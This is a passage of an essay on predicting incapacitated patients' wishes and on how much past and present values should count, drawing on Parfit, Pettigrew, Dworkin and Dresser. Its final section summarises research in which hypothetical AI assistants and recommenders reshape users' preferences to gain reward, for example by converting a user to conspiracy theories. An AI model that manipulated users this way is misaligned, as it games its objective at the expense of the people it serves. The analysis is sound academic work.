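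Sharadin favours strong incentives to write advance directives instead of a predictor, for example by requiring a directive for subsidised non-emergency care. Earp and colleagues reply that decades of encouragement have had limited success, and cite a review that found no evidence that advance care planning affects decisions at the end of life. Uptake is more encouraging than their reply suggests. *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* reports that, across 11 randomised trials, efforts to promote directives quadrupled the odds of writing one. If 20% of people would otherwise write one, that would raise the share to 50%. But a directive helps only if it covers the situation and doctors find and follow it.

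### Unnecessary or unhelpful?

Marchegiani argues that a personalised patient preference predictor (P4) fails whether or not the patient left relevant statements. Her example is Alice, who is unconscious after a car crash and would be completely paralysed if she survived. If Alice messaged a close friend a month earlier that she could imagine nothing worse, her family can read the message, and the P4 is unnecessary. The message is also better evidence, because fine-tuning discards information about when she wrote it, to whom, and whether she was joking. If Alice never wrote anything relevant, the P4 still produces an answer, but it has to rely on patterns from other people's text, which makes it a demographic predictor that appears to be personal.

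In the most realistic case, the patient's record contains conflicting views. Alice spent most of her life in a church that considered it a sin to withdraw life support from paralysed people, and she often repeated this teaching. Recently she told a friend that she had doubts, but she kept expressing the old view to her family because she feared their judgment. A model fine-tuned on her record would tend to repeat the view that appears most often. Giving recent texts more weight would not help much, because she recently expressed both views to different people.

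As an alternative, Marchegiani proposes a Patient Preference Retriever, which would search the patient's papers and quote statements for and against a treatment, each with its date, context and source. Earp and colleagues unintentionally support her case with their example of how a P4 might justify a prediction. In the example, the model cites a 1990 email in which a man wrote that he would never want to be kept alive in the state a friend's father was in after a stroke. A search tool could find the same email, whereas there is currently no reliable way to trace a fine-tuned model's answer to a particular text.

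Many weak clues can together support a prediction even if none of them would convince a family by itself, so the dilemma is less clear-cut than it looks. The interviews in the study by Park and colleagues helped a little even with questions that people had not clearly answered in them. That gain is modest for a decision about someone's life, but it is more than a retriever could offer when there is nothing decisive to quote.

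Retrieval is also selective. Marchegiani accepts that a search may miss something, and in *HorizonBench* a word search found the relevant conversation slightly less often than chance. Sorting the results also takes interpretation. Her imagined retriever lists "My faith is a big part of who I am" as evidence for continued treatment, although some religious people refuse it. Quoting people's messages also exposes more of their private lives, including secrets they kept from the relatives who would read the quotations.

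### Whether the model is a twin

Earp and colleagues have called the P4 a "digital psychological twin". In *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor*, Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani (2026) distinguish three things this could mean. The model might give answers that people would recognise as the patient's. It might also have access to the memories and experiences behind those answers and act consistently across all areas of life. It might even have feelings like the patient's. They argue that current systems are not twins in any of these senses.

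Their evidence on the least demanding meaning comes from a model fine-tuned on the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Researchers put ten philosophical questions to Dennett and collected four answers to each from the model, then asked people to pick out his answer from the five. Experts on his work chose correctly 51% of the time, compared with 20% by chance, and readers of a philosophy blog did about as well. Few patients leave as much relevant writing as Dennett did, so a model of a patient would probably do worse. But the test also depended on style, and a model could correctly predict that a patient would refuse a ventilator without sounding like her.

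Consistency across a whole life is also a doubtful standard for a predictor. Lund showed different sides of herself to her magazine and her sister, and a model that showed the same side to both would misrepresent her. Two of the other criticisms apply whatever the model is called. It is a fixed snapshot of someone who kept changing, and it may reach the right answer for reasons unrelated to that person. A family that hears the word "twin" may overlook both problems.

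### Asking people while they can answer

A model can also learn from medical choices that people make while they can still respond, instead of from their existing record. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, a project at the National University of Singapore, where Earp works, takes this approach. People work through structured scenarios, and the system tries to learn how they weigh longevity, comfort, independence and the burden on others as circumstances change. It then suggests treatments for new situations and shows which values led to each suggestion. An early prototype agreed with participants 86.7% of the time. NUS Medicine doesn't report how often relatives predicted the same choices, or how often always guessing the most common answer would have been right, so the result does not establish that the system predicts choices better than human surrogates.

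Other studies suggest that a few answers can be informative, but that language models do not always use them well. In Cheng's *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, GPT-4's accuracy on synthetic patients rose from 53% with five sample questions to 64% with ten, then levelled off. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) examined how people choose which of two patients should receive a transplant. Showing language models 20 of a person's choices hardly improved predictions of that person's other choices. A small neural network trained on the same choices was right 82% of the time, or 76% when people could also say they were undecided. The choices therefore contained enough information for better predictions, but the language models failed to extract it from the prompt. However, these decisions were about strangers, and people may reason differently about their own deaths.

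A person's reasons, as well as their choices, may help predict what they would want. *Incorporating patient values in large language model recommendations* tested a model on 50 scenarios with simulated patients. Three experts rated how well its recommendations reflected the patient's documented values, giving an average score of 3.58 out of 5. Scores were highest when those values were written as a short prose narrative.

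The advantage of asking is easiest to see for someone with an unusual wish. Suppose 75% of people would refuse a treatment, and one patient, asked directly, says she would accept it. If such answers match people's settled views 89% of the time, someone who would accept is about eight times as likely to give her answer as someone who would refuse, so the probability that she would accept rises from 25% to 73%. Now suppose nobody asked her, and the only evidence in her messages is a hopeful comment about a stranger's recovery. If people who would accept the treatment are twice as likely to leave such a comment, the probability rises only to 40%, and the best guess is still that she would refuse.

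Asking people directly also removes much of the selection in the evidence. Everyone gets the same questions, whether or not a relative's illness or a news story has raised the subject, and an interviewer can follow up an answer that conflicts with an earlier one. But healthy people must imagine illnesses they have never had, their answers may change, and some will say what they think their family wants to hear. Many people will never be interviewed, and their old messages may be the only personal evidence of their wishes. Messages written over decades can also show a change of mind that a single interview would miss.

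The two approaches can be combined if someone searches the papers early enough for the person to respond. Commentators on the P4 have suggested using it to draft an advance directive that the person then corrects. If Lund, at 75, had read a model-generated draft in which she refused any care that would take away her independence, she could have replied that this was how she had written for the magazine.

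## Arguments about which period of a life should count

Even a complete record of what a person valued at each age would not settle which of those values should guide a choice made on their behalf.

Suppose a man has a stroke at 60 and can no longer decide where to live. Option A is a flat of his own with visiting nurses, and option B is a room in his brother's house. The table shows each option's score out of ten, based on his values at three ages.

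| | At 20 | At 40 | At 60 | Total, equal weights | Total, weights of 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: own flat | 9 | 6 | 2 | 17 | 27 |
| B: brother's house | 2 | 4 | 8 | 14 | 34 |

Equal weights favour the flat by 17 to 14. If his values at 40 count double and those at 60 triple, the brother's house wins by 34 to 27. If only his latest values count, it wins by 8 to 2. These weights express how much each period should count, unlike the weights in the drift model.

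### Only present values count

The philosopher Richard Brandt thought it strange for someone to consult what he wanted ten years earlier when making a decision for himself. In 1979 Brandt defended the theory that a person's life goes well when their desires are satisfied. By 1982, according to Heathwood, he had concluded that no version of the theory could handle changing desires. In Heathwood's example, someone has always wanted rock and roll played on his fiftieth birthday, but his tastes change a week before, and his decades of wanting it hardly seem a reason to play it.

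The moral philosopher R. M. Hare described a boy who wants to be an engine-driver. Years later, when he is about to start a doctorate in Greek literature, somebody offers him the job. The boy's desire may have expired, as a wish for ice cream tomorrow does if the person no longer wants any by then. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit gave a case that this explanation does not cover. As a young man he wanted above all to be a poet, whether or not he would still want it later. He then lost the desire, and asked whether it gave him any reason to write poems now. The question is awkward for anyone who thinks a rational person must care equally about all parts of their life, because past desires would then count as much as future ones.

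In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Hedden gives a more general reason to set the past aside. He argues that the attitudes a person ought to have now do not depend directly on the attitudes they had before. In one of his cases, a machine scans a woman in New York, destroys her body and makes exact copies in Los Angeles and San Francisco. To work out what the Los Angeles copy should believe, we need to know her evidence, but not whether she is the same person as the woman in New York. Hedden concludes that rationality should not depend on facts about personal identity, so a person's beliefs about their own past attitudes should play the same role as their beliefs about other people's attitudes.

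That paper deals only with belief. Hedden extends the view to preferences in a book, which Lenman reviews in *Reasons without Humans* (2017). Hedden denies that rational people must keep the same basic preferences over time, but he holds that only one set of basic preferences is rational. His view therefore gives relatives no reason to follow a patient's current preferences merely because they are current.

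Lenman objects that practical reasoning aims at things that take time, such as a good life. In his variation on one of Parfit's cases, a nobleman donates to liberal causes when young and to conservative ones when old. The gifts cancel out, so the nobleman might as well have kept his money. Hedden replies that this is a misfortune but not a failure of rationality, because rational requirements apply to single actions, not to sequences.

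Someone who counts only present values needs the most recent part of a record, and can use older texts only as clues to what the person thinks now. In Lund's case, that means relying heavily on forum posts written for her neighbours. If the town talked mostly about floods and the school, the posts could make her loyalty to the town look stronger than it was.

The last few days of a life can be especially misleading. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, discusses a case that Brandt attributed to Parfit and James Griffin. Bill, a lifelong atheist, has always valued facing death without religion, but on his deathbed he is terrified and wants a priest. Brandt answered that Bill's new desire is not "ideal" and can be ignored. Pettigrew points out that Brandt had already ruled out Bill's past values, so ignoring the new desire as well leaves nothing to guide the decision.

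Pettigrew thinks Bill's values have not changed, and that fear is pulling him away from them, much as a box of chocolates tempts someone who still cares more about their health. He contrasts Bill with Brenda, an atheist who converts after several days in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà* and is then fatally injured on the way home. If Brenda asks for a priest, few people would object. Records of Bill's and Brenda's final hours would show the same request, so a reader would need records from the weeks before to tell a conversion from a moment of fear.

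### Past wishes that keep some force

In another of Parfit's cases, a young Russian count plans to give the land he will inherit to the peasants who farm it. He signs a document that only his wife can cancel, and she promises not to cancel it even if he asks. Years later, having lost his ideals, he asks her to cancel it. People can normally release others from promises made to them, but Parfit thinks the wife should still refuse. He argues that the older man is not, in the sense that matters morally, the person she made the promise to. This depends on *psychological connectedness*, the extent to which two stages of a life share things like memories, beliefs and values.

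Sympathy for the peasants may partly explain this verdict. Suppose instead that the young count had been a miser who made his wife promise to keep the land from the peasants, and that he later became generous. Far fewer people would then want her to keep the promise, which suggests that the original verdict depends partly on the young man having the better values.

Pettigrew instead bases the claims of the past on sacrifice. In one example, Roshni's grandmother gave up painting and long walks to teach her, and hoped she would go to university. It seems reasonable for Roshni to give that hope some weight even though her grandmother is dead. Pettigrew argues that people can be related to their past selves in the same way. In another example, Blandine spent years preparing to be a musician, and also studied hard at school so that she could support herself. Two weeks ago she lost interest in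 music, and she now wants to study physics. Pettigrew thinks she should give her younger self's wishes some weight, because she owes her university place to that self, who made sacrifices for music.

Pettigrew holds that the weight should grow with the size of the sacrifice, and that there is no obligation if the benefit was unjust. He also excludes anything done in the expectation of a return, which he regards as an investment. This condition is hard to apply to Blandine, whose younger self presumably practised in the hope of a career in music. Pettigrew has to suppose that she was trying to give her future self a good choice of careers, and only evidence of her motives at the time could show whether this is true.

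Satisfying a desire that a person has lost might also benefit their earlier self, even if it doesn't benefit them now. Dorsey (2011), in *Desire-satisfaction and Welfare as Temporal*, defends the view that a satisfied desire is good for a person at the times when they have that desire. Dorsey imagines someone who wants in 2010 to climb Everest in 2012, comes to hate the idea in 2011, and then has to climb anyway. On this view, the climb benefits that person in 2010 but not in 2012. Someone still has to decide whether a benefit to the earlier self justifies the misery of the later one.

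*Prudence for changing selves*, by the philosopher Krister Bykvist (2006), suggests a limit on such claims. Bykvist considers someone who will prefer being single if they marry and being married if they stay single. He argues that how a person would have felt about a life they never led is irrelevant to what they should do. The useful comparison is between how they would feel about marriage while married and about single life while single. If this also holds for decisions made on another's behalf, the 40-year-old's dread of living with his brother matters less than how he would feel at 60 once they lived together.

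To weigh a person's past wishes fairly, a reader needs records of promises and sacrifices as well as opinions, and these survive unevenly. Lund's letter about Singapore records what she gave up for her parents, but she may also have given up her weekends for years to defend independence in print, with no record of it. In that case, the reader would think she owed more to the past self who put family first than to the one who wrote the essays. Reading old diaries to find out may wrong the person who wrote them, since Munch argues in *What We Owe Past Selves* that people sometimes ought to respect the privacy of their own past selves.

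### Dworkin and Dresser on dementia

The best-known dispute about past wishes concerns Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student described in 1991. She enjoyed mystery novels without following the plot and painted the same picture over and over, and the student thought she was one of the happiest people he had met. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Dworkin supposes that Margo, before her illness, had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening disease if she developed dementia. The dispute is over whether doctors should obey that document if she now gets pneumonia.

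Dworkin distinguishes *experiential interests*, such as enjoying a novel, from *critical interests*, which concern whether a person's life as a whole has been good. Margo still has pleasures, but she can no longer form views about her life as a whole, so nothing has replaced the views she held when she signed the document. For Dworkin, autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives according to their own convictions. Margo can no longer do this, so her present wishes do not express her autonomy, and respecting it means following the document even though she seems content.

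Dresser replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that many people take life as it comes and care less than Dworkin assumes about its overall shape. People who sign advance directives may also know little about what living with dementia is like, and they cannot revise their decision once they find out. Drawing on Parfit's work, she adds that if Margo has little psychological connection to the woman who signed, it is unclear why that woman should decide whether Margo lives. Dresser would have carers consider what is good for the patient as she is now.

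Parfit's idea thus supports the earlier self's claim in the count's case but weakens it in Margo's. One relevant difference is that the count's document gives away land, whereas Margo's would let the person she has become die.

Dworkin would need to know when the man of 60 came to prefer his brother's house, because a missing date could reverse the decision. If the man formed the preference before the stroke, it replaced his earlier convictions and favours the room. If he formed it only afterwards, and the stroke had destroyed his ability to form convictions, the values he held at 40 would be the last ones that count, and they would favour the flat by 6 to 4.

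Dworkin gives most weight to considered statements and major choices. A reader who follows him might give Lund's essays too much weight because she polished them for publication, even though a hurried letter to her sister could express an equally deep conviction. Dresser gives most weight to evidence of how a patient is living now. If nurses mainly record falls and quarrels, the file will omit Margo's quiet afternoons with a novel, and a doctor who reads it will underestimate how much she enjoys her life.

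### Giving every self a weight

Pettigrew treats a person as a group whose members are their past, present and future selves. The self making the decision acts for the whole group and scores each option by a weighted average:

*U*(option) = α₁*U*₁(option) + α₂*U*₂(option) + … + αₙ*U*ₙ(option)

*U*₁ is the option's score under the first self's values, α₁ is that self's weight, and the weights add up to 1. In the two-option example, the flat scores 5.67 and the brother's house scores 4.67 when the weights are equal. When the weights are in the ratio 1 to 2 to 3, the flat scores 4.5 and the house scores 5.67. When the outcome is uncertain, the person uses their current beliefs about how likely each result is.

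Pettigrew argues against requiring equal weights. In his example, Aneri is choosing between the police and a job in conservation. Her past and present selves would each score a police career at 2, but she knows that police training tends to make people value conformity more, so her future self would score it at 18. All three would score conservation at 6 if she chose that. With equal weights, the police win by 22 to 18, but only because the job would change her values. Aneri should choose the police only if she gives her future self more than a quarter of the total weight. Equal weights would also imply that people in an oppressive society could do better by learning to approve of it than by trying to reform it.

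He suggests giving more weight to selves closely connected to the present one, whether through sacrifices, shared memories and beliefs, or similar values. Except for some obligations to past selves, he presents these as considerations rather than rules.

Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, argues that Pettigrew's theory leaves too much open. In one example, Fernando can commit a tenth of his pension to charity now, but he knows that when he retires he will want to spend it on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew thinks he should commit the money, since his present values deserve more weight than those he will hold in the distant future. Burri then imagines Fernanda, who wants portraits now and will prefer charity later. By the same reasoning, she should commit the money to portraits, which seems wrong. The theory could give extra weight to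 morally better values, but then it would need an account of which values are better. Burri still recommends the book, because she doubts that decision theory can offer much more practical guidance.

The theory also permits people to spend money reversing their own choices. Someone who always favours their current self might pay in the morning for a ticket to one musical, then pay again in the afternoon to swap it for a ticket to another that they could have had for free. Pettigrew accepts this but denies that it makes the person irrational, because no fixed set of preferences would do better in every situation. A family that always gave most weight to a patient's latest wishes could likewise pay to move him to his brother's house and then pay to move him back.

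Pettigrew's theory is about people who choose for themselves and set their own weights. When a patient cannot choose, a relative has to set the weights, and may favour the period in which the patient agreed with the relative.

All the scores must also be on the same scale. With equal weights, the flat beats his brother's house by 17 to 14. But if the man exaggerated everything at 20, and his scores from that age are halved to correct for it, the house wins by 13 to 12.5. A reader who takes passionate prose at face value may therefore give the young self more influence than the weights were meant to give it.

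A weighted view makes the whole record relevant, but errors matter most in the periods with the most weight. With weights of 1, 2 and 3, the brother's house leads by seven points. An error in one score from age 20 would have to exceed seven points to change the result, but an error of 2.4 points in a score from age 60 would be enough. If a biased sample from his last years raised the flat's score from 2 to 5, the flat would win by 36 to 34.

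### What the person would endorse on reflection

Another approach is to consider what the person would want if they were better informed and had thought it through. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, developed a version of this idea in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He imagines someone who wants a diamond and chooses box A because they believe the diamond is inside. If the diamond is in box B, there is a sense in which they want box B. Yudkowsky extends this idea from mistaken beliefs to a person's whole outlook by considering what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. He proposed that a powerful AI should act on the wishes humanity would have under those conditions, to the extent that those wishes agree.

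Relatives could ask the same question about one life. Suppose the man of 60 preferred his own flat until his forties, then came to prefer his brother's house. Whether he would endorse the change on reflection depends on what caused it.

- **Learning.** He saw a friend lie on the floor all night after a fall because nobody else was there. His younger self would probably have agreed if he had known the risk, so reflection supports the later preference.
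- **Pressure.** His brother threatened to stop visiting unless he moved in. If he only said that he preferred the room, his values never changed, and reflection would bring back the flat. But long pressure can change what someone really wants. After ten years in the police, Aneri might sincerely approve of her new respect for conformity, while the Aneri who is still choosing a career might sincerely reject it.
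- **Illness.** Depression convinced him that he did not deserve a home of his own. He would probably reject that belief after recovering. Dementia is harder, because imagining Margo with a good memory and clear judgment means imagining someone much like the woman who signed the document. Reflection would then favour Dworkin's answer from the start, and people who agree with Dresser could object that it ignores the patient who actually exists.
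- **Manipulation.** His brother wanted his pension and lied about the flats. The truth would undo that change. If the brother had instead spent years teaching him to distrust everyone outside the family, he might reject the truth and endorse his new outlook. Relatives could ask what he would have thought before the manipulation began, but first they would have to recognise it as manipulation.

People's wishes about their own values do not settle these cases either. Giang, another of Pettigrew's characters, values seriousness but wishes he cared a little more about fun. Pettigrew argues that if such wishes always decided the matter, they would override everything else a person values. In a review of Pettigrew's book, also titled *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Strohmaier (2021) suggests that the idea deserved more than the three pages Pettigrew gave it.

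Anyone who relies on reflection needs to know why a person's views changed as well as when. If a collection includes Lund's announcement that she now supports the flood wall but omits the engineer's report that persuaded her, she could appear to have given in to her neighbours. Her memoirs might mislead in the opposite way, by giving a good reason for a change she made for a poor one.

### AI systems that change the preferences they serve

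An AI assistant can change a person's values while trying to satisfy them. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine that Alice asks her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might find that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice would then eat badly and feel satisfied, although her earlier self would have been horrified.

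Carroll and colleagues model changing preferences with a *dynamic reward Markov decision process*. It has states and actions, as in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), but adds θ, the person's current state of mind. θ determines the reward function and can change in response to what the system does. Designers have to choose which θ's reward function to use when evaluating each action.

In their simplest example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. He dislikes the first exposure, which scores −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so each later exposure scores +100. If each exposure is scored by Bob's preferences at the time, the system breaks even after two exposures and comes out ahead from the third. Recommender systems that learn from clicks have roughly this objective. If Bob's original preferences count throughout, the system leaves him alone. But if he was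 already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it will keep him that way even if he would otherwise have changed his mind.

The researchers compare eight objectives and find a weakness in each.

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Can reward making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores earlier objections |
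| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in old preferences |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have developed without the AI | Cannot aim for anything better, and may still lead to harmful influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, with no influence allowed | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, ignoring the future | Can still reward clickbait |
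| Privileged reward | One set of preferences chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every set of preferences the person could have | May permit only inaction |

Carroll and colleagues classify Yudkowsky's proposal under privileged reward. They add that serving a person's correct preferences could still change those preferences. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

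They also show that the mathematics cannot always separate good influence from bad. The same numbers that describe Bob's conversion could describe a change most people would welcome, such as a student coming to love a subject they once found dull. Telling the two apart requires knowing how the change happened. An assistant's logs may not contain that information, because they begin when the person starts using the assistant. If Bob's clicks are the only record, they may show years of enthusiasm for conspiracy theories and almost nothing about what he wanted before.

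The ParetoUD objective requires the system's behaviour to score at least as highly as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person could have. Applied to the man of 60, this would protect the preferences he held at each earlier age. If staying in hospital counts as doing nothing and scores 3 at every age, the flat fails because it scores only 2 at 60, and his brother's house fails because it scores only 2 at 20, so he stays in hospital. If everything he wrote at 20 had been lost, his brother's house would pass, because there would be no record of the preferences under which it scores below 3.
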